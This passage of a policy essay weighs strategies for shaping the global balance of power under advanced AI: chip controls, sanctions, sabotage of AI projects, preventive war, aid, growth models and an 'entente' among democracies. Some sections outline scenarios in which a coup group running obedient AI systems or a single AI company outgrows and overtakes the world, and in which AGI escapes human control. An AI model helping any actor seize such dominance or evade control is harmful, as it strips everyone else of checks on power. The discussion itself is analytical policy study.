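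Anthropic has a commercial interest in these conclusions. It competes with Chinese AI companies, and its business could benefit from each measure it recommends: limiting those companies' access to chips, preventing them from copying American models and promoting exports of American AI. This is a reason to look for evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Other sources have interests too. Chinese executives who complain about a chip shortage would like to buy more chips, and Chinese officials who call the controls futile would like Washington to drop them. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, makes a separate criticism of Anthropic, accusing it of an almost religious confidence that ignores contradictory evidence.

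The 4% figure compares only Huawei's output with Nvidia's, and it partly reflects planned production because it comes from the companies' roadmaps. Chinese AI developers can also use chips from other domestic manufacturers, chips they stockpiled, chips they bought legally or through smugglers, and chips they rent abroad. Anthropic cites another study, which estimates that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The 4% figure implies a ratio of 25 to one. Even with stricter controls, then, the projected gap in usable compute is much smaller than the gap between Huawei and Nvidia.

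The gap between the models is even smaller. Anthropic estimates that the best American systems are at least several months ahead, though it calls such estimates uncertain. If compute matters as much as the company argues, a follower with so few chips should be further behind. Anthropic says the gap is this small because Chinese companies evade export controls. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which is possible because American export law covers selling chips but not renting them remotely. Some companies also use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation.

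*Hard Then, Harder Now* gives more weight to Chinese ingenuity. In 2023, Huawei released a phone containing a 7-nanometre chip that the Chinese firm SMIC had made without the most advanced lithography machines. (Smaller numbers indicate more advanced chips.) SMIC later made 5-nanometre chips, but the leading Taiwanese manufacturer had by then reached 3 nanometres, and a far larger share of its chips were usable. Companies have also linked many weaker chips together. One expert estimated that a Chinese firm might need 3,000 of Nvidia's export-compliant H800 chips to match 1,000 of its H100s. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that experts said rivalled American ones, though DeepSeek had trained it on fewer and less advanced chips. Controls may speed up innovation by forcing companies to write more efficient software.

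Stricter enforcement against smuggling, chip rental and distillation should lengthen the American lead if these channels keep China close, but it will achieve much less if efficient engineering does. Both are probably at work, and no evidence here shows clearly how much each contributes. According to American officials and media reports, DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips, which supports Anthropic's account. But these channels would be hard to block in any case. American officials believe a buyer can set up a shell company in days, while investigators may need years to uncover it.

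The value of a one- or two-year lead also depends on how it is used. Anthropic hopes that democracies would use the time to set rules for AI and would be in a stronger position to engage China on safety. But a lead that ended before shares of the future became permanent would leave those shares much as they would have been without it, unless the leader used the time to secure a lasting advantage. Nobody could then check the leader, and the outcome would depend on its own safeguards.

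### Economic sanctions

Sanctions go further than export controls by cutting a target off from ordinary trade, finance or investment. Some are meant to make a government change a policy, others to reduce its resources. To work, they must come from countries whose markets the target cannot easily replace, and they usually need a demand that the target would rather accept than remain under sanctions. The target can find other trading partners, retaliate, or pass the hardship on to its citizens.

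*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, is the best-known attempt to count how often sanctions succeed. The 1990 edition covered 115 cases since the First World War and classed 40, about a third, as successes. They gave each case two scores from one to four, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed, and counted it as a success if the product was nine or more.

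The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in 1997 and accepted only five, which lowers the success rate from 35% to about 4%. He argued that force had settled 18 of the others, that in eight there was no evidence that the target had conceded, that six were not economic sanctions, and that three were indeterminate. The counts differ largely because Pape wanted cases in which sanctions worked without force, whereas Hufbauer and his co-authors also credited sanctions that had helped.

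Both counts may also leave out some of the most successful cases. If a government gives in to a threat of sanctions, the sender never imposes them, and the case may not enter the data. The sanctions that senders do impose are then mostly against governments that have already decided to endure them. Including threats therefore tends to raise the success rate.

For a longtermist, the success rate of sanctions for each type of goal matters more than the overall rate. In their 2007 edition, which covered 204 cases, Hufbauer and his colleagues found that sanctions succeeded about half the time when the sender wanted a modest change of policy, but only about three times in ten when it wanted to impair the target's military power. Most of the cases involved a large economy pressuring a much smaller one. A dominant actor would be a far harder target, because its trading partners depend on it as well.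 Making a country poorer is also easier than reducing its relative power, because sanctions hurt the senders too. States that refuse to join pick up the trade, so they are the most likely to gain, whatever their values.

### Sabotage

Sabotage damages particular facilities, such as a weapons laboratory or a data centre, without trying to impoverish the whole country. It requires good intelligence and a target with few substitutes. It can backfire. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to secret work on enriching uranium, which was harder for outsiders to watch.

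The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence through sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance by building AI far more capable than people, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could start by spying and secretly disrupting model training, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and bomb the data centres if nothing else worked. Each state would know the others could do this, so none would try to dominate.

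The rivals' threat is credible, on this account, because a state with such a system might use it to disarm everyone else, or might lose control of it and destroy everyone, itself included. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest making the arrangement more stable by agreeing on what each step of escalation would look like, placing data centres far from cities and making AI projects more open to inspection.

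Detection is the most obvious difficulty. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a training run meant to produce a dominant AI may look like an ordinary commercial one, and the crucial advance might be a new algorithm, which satellites cannot detect. Suppose that one large AI project in a hundred is a real attempt at dominance, and that an intelligence agency correctly identifies 90% of real attempts but also raises the alarm over 5% of harmless projects. About 85% of its alarms would be false, because there are so many more harmless projects. If states waited for better evidence, they might act too late.

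Sabotage could also lead to war. A cyberattack that delayed a project by a few weeks would not protect anyone for long, since developers can keep copies of their models and start again. Stopping a determined state might require repeated attacks or bombing, possibly on the territory of a nuclear power, and the targeted government might not believe that the attacker would stop at a data centre. Governments that expected sabotage would also hide, spread out and fortify their projects, making later projects harder to detect. Supporters can reply that states that fear domination will consider sabotage anyway, and that agreed rules would make it less dangerous than improvisation. This is a reasonable argument for discussing limits, but states might not respect them in a crisis.

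Deterrence of this kind would preserve a balance of power without favouring the more benevolent side, because a cruel government could sabotage a kind one as easily as the reverse. A small power like B might lack the spies and weapons to take part, and would then depend on A and other large powers to restrain each other.

### Preventive war and Bertrand Russell

A government wages preventive war when it fears that an adversary will be stronger later and decides to fight while it still has the advantage. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon, contrasts this with pre-emption, in which an enemy attack is imminent or has already begun. It notes that leaders can easily blur the difference, since they may regard an adversary's rearmament, or even its population growth, as an attack already under way.

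The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 was the most serious test of this idea. Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread in those years and influenced American military planners, though leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the thought of striking first. The most surprising sympathiser was Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who had opposed the First World War.

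Russell thought that the Soviet Union would soon learn to make atomic bombs and that promises not to use them would be worthless. He believed that only a world government with its own armed forces could prevent a nuclear war, and that the Soviet Union was the main obstacle to creating one. He also believed that Stalin had inherited Hitler's ambitions, so concessions would only encourage new demands. In a 1947 lecture described in the newspaper report *Europe's Fate in New War*, he predicted that a Soviet Union armed with atomic bombs would make demands in China, Persia and Greece that America would resent. If war was likely anyway, he thought, it would be less terrible if it came early, while only one side had nuclear weapons.

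Russell concluded from these premises that the West should threaten war while it had the advantage. In 1946, the United States had proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. In a letter to an American psychiatrist, Russell (1948) wrote that the countries in favour of international control should form an alliance and threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it joined and permitted inspections.

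Scholars still dispute whether this amounted to advocating preventive war. David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that it did not, because Russell offered the Soviets a way to avoid the war and hoped they would take it. He compares Russell to a police officer who mentions the death penalty to obtain a confession, not to a prosecutor who asks a court to impose it. Perkins (1994) instead classifies Russell's position as conditional, rather than unconditional, advocacy of preventive war. During the 1950s, Russell repeatedly denied having advocated preventive war, but when a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had, he replied, as The Spectator (1996) recalls, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He then explained that he had wanted to pressure the Soviets and had been ready to go to war if they refused.

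The distinction matters more for judging Russell's character than for judging his policy. He accepted that anyone who makes such a threat must be prepared to carry it out, and in his letter of May 1948 he wrote that he did not expect the Soviets to yield without war. To defend a threat he expected to fail, he had to show that the war itself would be worth fighting.

Russell acknowledged that such a war would devastate Western Europe. Military strategists had told him that neither air power nor atomic bombs could stop the Soviet army from overrunning it. He wrote that the first atomic bombs would have to fall there because Soviet territory would be out of reach. The Soviets would send nearly all educated people to labour camps, where most would die, and Western Europe would be "lost to civilization for centuries". He still concluded, "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while."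 In terms of the three-actor example, he was prepared to lose much of B to defeat A.

No Western government issued the ultimatum. The Office of Net Assessment thinks the main reason was Americans' strong moral aversion to starting wars. It also cites the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler. Kennan thought Soviet leaders could be patient because they believed history was on their side. He recommended firmly containing their expansion without public threats, because such threats might leave them unable to back down without losing face.

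The strategists' advice to Russell shows how hard it is to time a preventive war. They told him that the West would be in a better position in a few years, when the Soviet Union would still have no atomic bombs. The Soviets tested one in August 1949, less than sixteen months after he passed this on. The test should not have been a complete surprise, since *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* reports that most experts after Hiroshima had expected it to take four or five years. The argument for an early war outlasted the American monopoly. Time's *Background For War* (1950) set out the case for fighting soon because America's atomic superiority would never be greater. People can make this kind of argument in any year when a leader's advantage is shrinking.

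In 1948, Russell ranked a lasting division of the world into two blocs as the best realistic outcome, but thought it unlikely. That division did last, and the two sides avoided a direct war for four decades before Soviet communism collapsed. The risk may still have been large, because a world with a one-in-three chance of nuclear war would usually escape it. Russell was right that an arms race would follow if the Soviets refused international control, but wrong that they would almost certainly either conquer Europe or have to be fought. His policy would have caused much of the destruction he feared.

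### Whether vast stakes license violence

Critics of longtermism worry that it could make policies like this look reasonable. The philosopher Peter Singer warned in 2021 that treating extinction as humanity's overriding concern can make present suffering seem trivial and appear to justify almost anything that improves the odds of survival. If 10^16 lives are still to come, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million saves ten billion lives in expectation, so a war that achieved this might seem justified even if it killed a billion people.

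One reply is that large stakes increase the harm from a mistaken judgement as much as the benefit from a correct one. By the same arithmetic, if the war raised the risk of extinction by one in a million, the expected loss would be ten billion lives, on top of those it killed directly. Nobody can predict a great war's effect on that risk to within one in a million, or even be sure whether it would raise or lower it.

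This answers the simplest version of the objection, but it would not persuade someone who felt sure about the direction of the effect. Many longtermists therefore also accept the usual moral ban on killing people to prevent harms that others might cause later. American officials gave more practical reasons for restraint in NSC-68, a 1950 policy document that Blitz quotes. They feared that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive", and that many people abroad would doubt that the war was just. A victory of that kind would make it harder to build the satisfactory international order that winning was meant to bring about.

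An absolute ban on violence would be too strict for most people. Russell opposed nearly all wars but supported the one against Hitler, and few longtermists would object to destroying a laboratory that was about to release an extinction-level virus. Bostrom's willingness to strike a country as a last resort is an exception of this type. But such exceptions can grow. In 1945, Russell allowed for a war to establish world government only if its opponents could be beaten "without a completely exhausting struggle". Less than three years later, he favoured a war that he expected to ruin Western Europe for centuries.

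He made this change without any longtermist theory, so giving up longtermism would not remove the temptation. People have also excused mass killing in the name of national survival, religion and revolution. But longtermists can cite larger benefits, which would arrive so late that no one could check whether the killing had been worthwhile. Longtermists who want to keep an exception for emergencies have good reason to base it on evidence that others can examine, such as signs of an imminent attack, rather than on an estimate of how a rival would use the distant future.

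## Strengthening benevolent rivals

Anyone who wants to strengthen B can promote its growth, share technology with it, form alliances, improve its institutions or help it claim new resources early. These methods are gentler than weakening A, but in the three-actor example B grew by 80%, from 25 units to 45, which is far more than outside help usually achieves.

### The Marshall Plan

The best-known attempt to strengthen friendly countries against a hostile one is the Marshall Plan, which sent $12.5 billion of American aid to Western Europe between 1948 and 1951. When George Marshall, the American secretary of state, proposed it in June 1947, Europe could not earn enough dollars to pay for the food and other imports it needed. He hoped aid would create conditions in which free institutions could exist. In *The Marshall Plan*, a review of the economic research, Crafts (2011) considers Congress's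 support inconceivable without the Cold War and notes that the communist coup in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 ensured a large majority for the plan.

The programme was generous, costing the United States a little over 1% of its national income, but it was small relative to the economies that received it. Recipients got aid worth about 2% of their GDP a year on average, from 0.4% for Sweden to 5.7% for Austria. About a quarter of the aid was food, animal feed and fertiliser, and only 12% was machinery and vehicles. Each government paid the value of the goods, in its own currency, into a fund that it could spend with American approval. France spent most of its fund on power, mining, transport and other production, while Britain used 97% of its own to reduce the national debt.

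These figures imply an upper limit on the direct effect. If recipients had invested all the aid, investment would have risen by two percentage points of GDP. Europe's capital stock was worth about two years of output, so it would have grown about one percentage point faster each year. Economists usually assume that 1% more capital yields about 0.35% more output, so annual growth would have risen by at most 0.35 points. Crafts reports estimates by Barry Eichengreen and Marc Uzan that each dollar of aid actually raised investment by only about 36 cents. But that investment was unusually productive, and they estimate that aid raised annual growth by 0.3 points. If aid raised B's growth by this much and did nothing else, B would need almost 200 years to gain the 20 units in the example.

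The Marshall Plan probably did more by changing how European countries traded. After the war, a country could not freely use the currency it earned from one neighbour to pay another, so each pair of countries had to balance its trade. Suppose France wanted to sell 100 units of goods to Germany, Germany 100 to Italy, and Italy 100 to France. None of these sales could go ahead, although all three would have broken even overall. The European Payments Union, which began in 1950 with American backing, cancelled such debts against one another and lent to countries that were temporarily short. By 1958, trade within Europe was 2.3 times its 1950 level. Crafts cites an estimate that economic integration had raised European incomes by nearly 20% by the mid-1970s.

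The Marshall Plan deserves credit for only part of that gain, because Europe could have reached freer trade in other ways. Spain was in neither the plan nor the Payments Union. It opened its economy in 1959, and its income per person then grew almost one percentage point a year faster until the mid-1970s. The plan may mainly have brought forward a change that most countries would have made a few years later.

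Aid may also have made political bargains easier. To stop inflation, governments had to cut their deficits, and in France and Italy rival groups were each waiting for the other to accept the cost. A transfer of 2% of GDP made giving way less painful. Crafts finds this plausible but hard to prove. *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951*, an overview on the economic history site EH.Net, suggests that American raw materials may also have relieved bottlenecks in key German industries, so that small deliveries had large effects. It adds that most such effects were probably temporary.

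The plan also tried to share technology directly, through a ten-year, $300 million programme that sent Europeans to study American firms and gave them technical advice afterwards. The official who launched it later claimed that firms commonly raised productivity by 25% to 50% after a visit, but nobody had compared them with similar firms that had not made a visit. Crafts and Stephen Broadberry found that the British industries the programme had studied improved no faster than others. British firms generally thought American methods unsuitable, workers resisted change, and weak competition allowed inefficient firms to survive.

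Institutions seem to explain much of the difference in results between the Marshall Plan and later aid programmes. On average, aid has not raised growth in developing countries, but Western Europe already had skilled workers, reasonably competent governments and long experience of markets. Crafts quotes research on World Bank lending concluding that the key is "to find good candidates to support". This suits longtermists, because the honest courts and competent officials that would help B use aid well might also restrain its leaders. However, a well-meaning B with weak institutions could receive a great deal of help and gain little power from it.

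The American experience is less encouraging about attaching conditions to help. Governments needed American approval to spend their funds, which should have given the United States influence over their policies. But it badly wanted moderate governments in France and Italy to survive, so it had to release the money. It also valued Britain too much as an ally to seriously try to stop the British government from nationalising industries. Longtermists who support B because it is the best available rival to A would face the same difficulty if they asked B to accept limits on its power.

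### How a bloc could outgrow the world

Aid on the scale of the Marshall Plan could not overturn a large gap in power, but a modest advantage could become enormous if growth kept accelerating. Tom Davidson makes this argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative and tentative. Two economies that grow exponentially at the same rate stay the same relative size, so if America's output is eight times Britain's today, it would still be eight times Britain's after a century of such growth.

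AGI could change this by letting countries turn output directly into more labour. Robots and AI systems would produce goods, their owners would invest the proceeds in more robots and AI systems, and the larger workforce would produce still more. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

He illustrates the idea with the equation

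Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t),

where Y(t) is output at time t, Y0 is output at the start, and k is a constant that sets the pace. Under this equation, an economy's growth rate always equals k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If k is 0.01 and two economies start with outputs of 2 and 1, the gap develops as follows.

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Share of total output |
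|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% to 33% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% to 14% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% to 2% |

The equation gives the larger economy infinite output at t = 50, so it must stop being accurate before then. Davidson's argument requires only that output starts doubling at least every couple of years before the equation stops being accurate. He thinks output could double in weeks with the best possible technology.

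Trade is the most obvious complication. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves as a single economy three times its size and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson thinks an AI leader could reach that level, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. He estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

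A narrow majority would be enough, although its effect would take longer to show. If two blocs start with outputs of 1.1 and 0.9 and k is again 0.01, the contest would still look close at t = 45, when the larger bloc has 59% of the total. Its share then rises to 74% at t = 80 and 96% at t = 90.

In the three-actor example, A ends up exactly at this threshold, because either weakening A or strengthening B leaves A with half of the world's power. If power grew as output does in Davidson's equation, B's position would depend on C, because B and C could keep level with A by trading as one economy, but A would outgrow them both if they did not.

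Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, including the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print their finest patterns. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson replies that a break in trade would hurt everyone. If every country's output fell by two thirds, a leader with 60% of the total would still have 60%, and it could then grow back quickly. Alternatively, the leader could use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms, or reduce its trade gradually so that its output never fell.

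This reply assumes that the losses would be roughly equal. If the leader's output fell by two thirds and everyone else's by only half, its 60:40 advantage would become an even split. A country that depended on a few foreign suppliers might therefore lose its majority by breaking with them.

Davidson takes the spread of technology much more seriously. The leader has to invent new technologies, but followers can copy them, which helped Japan and later China grow much faster than the United States for long periods. DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI made systems like o1 easier to reproduce simply by announcing o1 and publishing a graph of its performance.

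Companies would also have strong reasons to sell their technology abroad. AI systems could supply expertise, but most of the world's workers, factories and machines are outside the United States. An American company might therefore earn most by helping a German factory build advanced robots. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. American companies might still take much of the profit, but Germany would have the machines and could tax what they produced.

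Copying could be too slow to help rivals if progress became fast enough. If AI systems in the leading country did research a hundred times faster than people, six months of their work would equal fifty years of human research. Rivals with only human engineers would still be taking the first new products apart when those products became obsolete. But if the rivals had AI nearly as good as the leader's, they would copy faster too, and copying would still usually be easier than inventing from scratch.

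Outgrowing the world could also set a dangerous precedent. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of the world economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and leave the rest behind, 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the other 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the bloc. Davidson suggests that members might take the risk anyway or use AI to make binding promises to one another. He finds two other replies most convincing: a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and if the bloc were a single country, its government could stop groups from splitting off. The reply about ideology is weaker than it looks, because democracies that had just excluded half the world might find new reasons to disagree about who counted as a good democracy.

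Davidson concludes that a country or bloc could outgrow the rest of the world if it had more than half of world output, accepted a temporary loss of income and made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. If China took the lead in AI, a Chinese bloc might do the same to the United States and its allies.

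### When strengthening becomes denial

On this scale, strengthening B would also mean weakening A. B could outgrow A only by keeping new technology away from it, which would mean banning profitable exports, guarding research and cutting trade. A would see these measures as an attempt to weaken it and would have the same reasons to retaliate as against any other embargo. Other countries would lose too. In the original example, strengthening B raised the world's power from 100 units to 120, but Davidson notes that blocking sales would lower even the leader's own output.

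More modest growth requires none of this. B can improve its schools, infrastructure and research while trading freely, and may rise from 25 units to 30 without alarming anyone. But A will eventually copy much of what B invents, so open growth is a good way to make the world richer and a less reliable way to change how its wealth is divided.

Davidson also expects a democracy to find it difficult to keep technology from other countries, since its companies would compete to sell abroad and many of its citizens would object to making everyone poorer, especially if the policy excluded other democracies. A small group that had taken power in a coup, with obedient AI systems running the government and the economy, would face far less resistance. So if B looks capable of outgrowing the world, that is some reason to worry that such a group controls it.

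A single company might coordinate even more tightly. Davidson considers one with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion worth of robots and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. If the monopoly lasted another nine months and the company doubled its capital every month, it would have $512 trillion worth and could overtake everyone else. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because a government would have strong reasons to intervene, but not absurd. People who try to strengthen B by helping its AI companies should therefore ask whether B would still control them afterwards.

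Even if B outgrew everyone else, it might be unable to dictate to a small nuclear-armed state unless it had the technology to disarm that state first. Davidson deliberately does not consider whether other countries would use force to stop a bloc from pulling ahead.

### Claiming new resources

A country could also gain power by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would have an economy far larger than any that stayed on Earth. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of these resources. Moving first might bring large advantages, but other countries could anticipate the attempt and try to prevent it. The leading country might try to reassure them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty.

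If countries took resources in proportion to their output, their shares would not change, but those shares could become permanent. In Davidson's example, the United States reaches 90% of world output because its technology is temporarily far ahead. If it did nothing else, its growth would slow as its technology approached the limits of what is possible, and other countries would catch up. But if it took 90% of the solar system's resources first, its rivals would have only a tenth even after matching its technology.

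This makes the timing of help to B important. Suppose help raises B's share of world power from 25% to 40% for ten years, before rivals catch up and it falls back to 25%. If countries divide the solar system in proportion to power during those ten years, B keeps 40% of it. If they divide it later, B gets 25%, the same as without help. Support for B's rockets, or for its standing in negotiations over space, could therefore be more valuable than the same amount of general economic aid. It could also provoke A more, since A would have good reason to fear a permanent loss.

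### When an early lead lasts

Davidson describes how a lead could grow but does not estimate how strong the forces against it would be. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) examines this question with a formal model. Sytsma, who developed the term in a report for RAND, says a leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself and widens faster than a follower can respond. A leader that is far ahead does not have this advantage if the gap is closing.

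The model has a leader and a follower, either of which could be a country or a bloc. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in their supply of chips, data centres and other hardware. Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's level and the follower's. In the simplest version, hardware is plentiful, investment responds quickly and any temporary head start is over. If x is the gap in quality and z is the gap in use, then

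rate of change of x = λx × x + β × z

rate of change of z = ρ × x + λz × z.

The λ terms describe how each gap would grow or shrink without the other's influence. They are negative if followers copy technology and markets become saturated. β measures how much wider use improves the leader's AI, for instance by producing data, and ρ measures how much better AI encourages wider use. The lead fades if λx + λz is negative and λx × λz is greater than β × ρ.

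Suppose both λ terms are −0.2, so each gap would shrink by about a fifth each year if nothing else affected it. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, the product of the λ terms, so the lead fades. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the lead grows without limit even though the follower constantly copies the leader's technology.

Sytsma calls this pathway a development flywheel. Another is an intelligence explosion, in which λx is positive because better AI helps to build still better AI. The third is a hardware moat, which can form when chips and data centres are scarce. The leader spends its extra income on more hardware, runs more AI on it, learns from doing so and earns still more. Scarcity slows the leader at first, but it can slow the poorer follower even more.

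Because nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with an advantage that lasted between three and 24 months. After 20 years, between 39% and 62% of runs had produced a hundredfold gap in income, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly investment responded. Such a gap requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for two decades. Another 20% to 24% of runs had conditions under which the lead would fade. In the remaining runs, the gap was growing much more slowly, and the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years.

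These percentages depend heavily on the range chosen for λx and are not forecasts. Sytsma drew λx uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 62% of runs included an intelligence explosion from the start. He based the upper limit on estimates of how much automated AI research could speed up software progress and on simple assumptions about how much of the speed-up the leader would keep. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λx. About 1,500 runs would be expected to lack an intelligence explosion, and only 82 of these, roughly one in eighteen, reached a hundredfold gap. The hardware moat accounted for 80 of the 82 and the development flywheel for two.

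The model therefore gives little support to the idea that ordinary economic feedback would often create overwhelming dominance within 20 years. It gives more support to the idea that an intelligence explosion would probably do so if it were confined to one side. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time to the hundredfold gap of about ten years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one.

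Sytsma also tested two responses a follower could make once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" combined chip controls with other measures to slow the leader's research and hardware accumulation, while "ecosystem containment" tried to limit how widely other countries used the leader's AI. Without an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs that would otherwise have reached one, compared with 19% for strong containment. With an intelligence explosion, the figures were about 12% and 1%. Acting earlier generally helped, though without an explosion, strong denial was almost equally effective across a range of early starting points.

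Both responses are forms of weakening, and Sytsma did not test a follower that concentrated on strengthening itself. The equations depend only on ratios, so they would not distinguish strengthening the follower from weakening the leader. Doubling the quality of the follower's AI closes the gap exactly as much as halving that of the leader's. The model leaves out any differences between the two strategies in cost, danger and benefit to the rest of the world.

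The equations show which kinds of help would last. In the example where β and ρ are both 0.3, the gaps eventually grow by about 10% a year. A one-off gift of technology that halved both gaps would delay the leader by about seven years, but the gaps would still grow. Help that permanently improved the follower's ability to learn from others could make them shrink instead, if the improvement were large enough. This is another argument for investing in B's universities, engineers and competent firms, although the British response to American factory methods suggests that such abilities are hard to supply from outside.

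The model leaves out alliances, third parties and most trade, and it assumes that people can deploy AGI reliably and keep it under control. It also doesn't specify which actor leads. These results describe the danger B faces if A leads, or how B could become a dominant actor itself if B leads.

### The entente strategy

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed combining strengthening with denial. In his "entente" strategy, a coalition of democracies would try to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its supply chains, developing AI quickly and limiting its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use the lead to achieve military superiority, and would also offer to share AI's benefits with a growing number of countries in return for their support. Amodei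 compares this bargain with Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Eventually, even the coalition's adversaries would find it better to accept the offer than to keep competing.

This plan deals with one weakness of simply outgrowing the world, because countries outside the coalition would have something to gain from its success. The Marshall Plan worked in a similar way. The United States offered a place in it to the Soviet Union and its satellites, and although the Soviets refused, the offer made it easier to present the plan as something other than an attack. (Crafts thinks Congress would probably have withdrawn its support if they had accepted.)

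Winning support could also conflict with keeping the lead. Davidson's argument requires the leading bloc to stop its technology from spreading, whereas Amodei's coalition would win support by sharing the benefits of its technology. It could try to share medicines, cheap energy and limited access to AI while keeping the chips and the most capable models at home. But if Davidson is right about German factories, even limited access might lead to advanced robots all over the world. The coalition would probably lose its lead sooner if it shared generously, but it would have little to offer if it shared very little.

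The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the strategy soon afterwards in the LessWrong essay *The Hopium Wars* (2024). His main objection is that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a suicide race because everyone loses as soon as either side builds AGI that nobody can control. If neither A nor B controls the AI that wins the race, it doesn't matter how well B would use its share of the future.

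Tegmark proposes instead that developers build AI tools that people can control, and hold off on AGI until they can show that it would be safe. He thinks the United States and China could each adopt binding safety standards to protect themselves from their own companies, without having to trust each other. Both would then have an interest in persuading the rest of the world to do the same.

A supporter of the entente could reply that a lead would make caution easier, because a coalition two years ahead could spend one of those years on safety and still be in front. Anthropic later made a similar case for a longer American lead. The reply works only if the leader is willing to slow down and can tell when it needs to. It is also stronger if the lead comes from denying chips to rivals rather than from developing AI faster, which brings the dangerous technology closer for everybody. A weakness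 of Tegmark's proposal is that each government would have to believe that its companies could lose control of AGI and that the other government was not secretly developing it anyway.

The two men disagree mainly about how hard AGI will be to control. If a year or two of extra work would probably solve the problem, the entente could be a reasonable gamble for those who trust the coalition. If solving it will take decades, a lead of a year or two achieves very little. Someone who does not trust the coalition's members has reason to object in either case, since Amodei hopes that the democracies' lead might last.

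### Middle powers

Longtermists could instead strengthen middle powers such as Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, which have enough wealth or technology to influence events but no realistic prospect of dominating the world. Their values may be as good as those of the strongest democracy, and helping them is less likely to create a new dominant actor.

Middle powers can have influence beyond their size. Suppose A has 45% of world output, B has 30%, and a group of middle powers has the remaining 25%. In Davidson's model, any two of these could form a trading bloc with more than half of world output and outgrow the third. Neither A nor B could be sure of staying ahead without the middle powers, who could therefore demand that B share its technology or accept limits on how it uses a lead. They would lose this leverage as soon as A or B passed 50% alone, so strengthening B too much could remove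 one of the best checks on B.

Some middle powers also control inputs that everyone needs. A country developing AGI would want the cooperation of ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. If a competing developer were only a few months behind, these companies could wait and bargain with both. They would have much less bargaining power with a leader that stayed several years ahead, because it might have time to replace them.

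Spreading help among many countries can be better or worse than giving it all to B. Suppose every government has a 20% chance of becoming tyrannical. Whether outsiders give ten units of power to B or one unit to each of ten middle powers, they should expect two units to end up with tyrants. If all that matters is how many units are in good hands, the two choices are equally good. Spreading the help is better if a tyrant could conquer its neighbours with ten extra units but not with one. It is worse if A can easily dominate ten small countries but would hesitate to confront one strong one.

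Middle powers therefore need to cooperate, and outsiders have helped countries do so before. The European Payments Union received $350 million of Marshall aid, less than 3% of the total. Yet Crafts thinks the economic integration it encouraged was perhaps the most important way the Marshall Plan raised long-run productivity. Shared data centres or joint purchases of chips might give today's middle powers a similar reason to act together, provided they do so before either A or B can manage without them.

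## Effects on war and on unsafe technology races

The share model did not estimate how much each strategy changes the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. A shift in power could lower that chance by starting a war between great powers or by pushing rivals to deploy a dangerous technology before they know how to make it safe.

### Why a declining power may attack first

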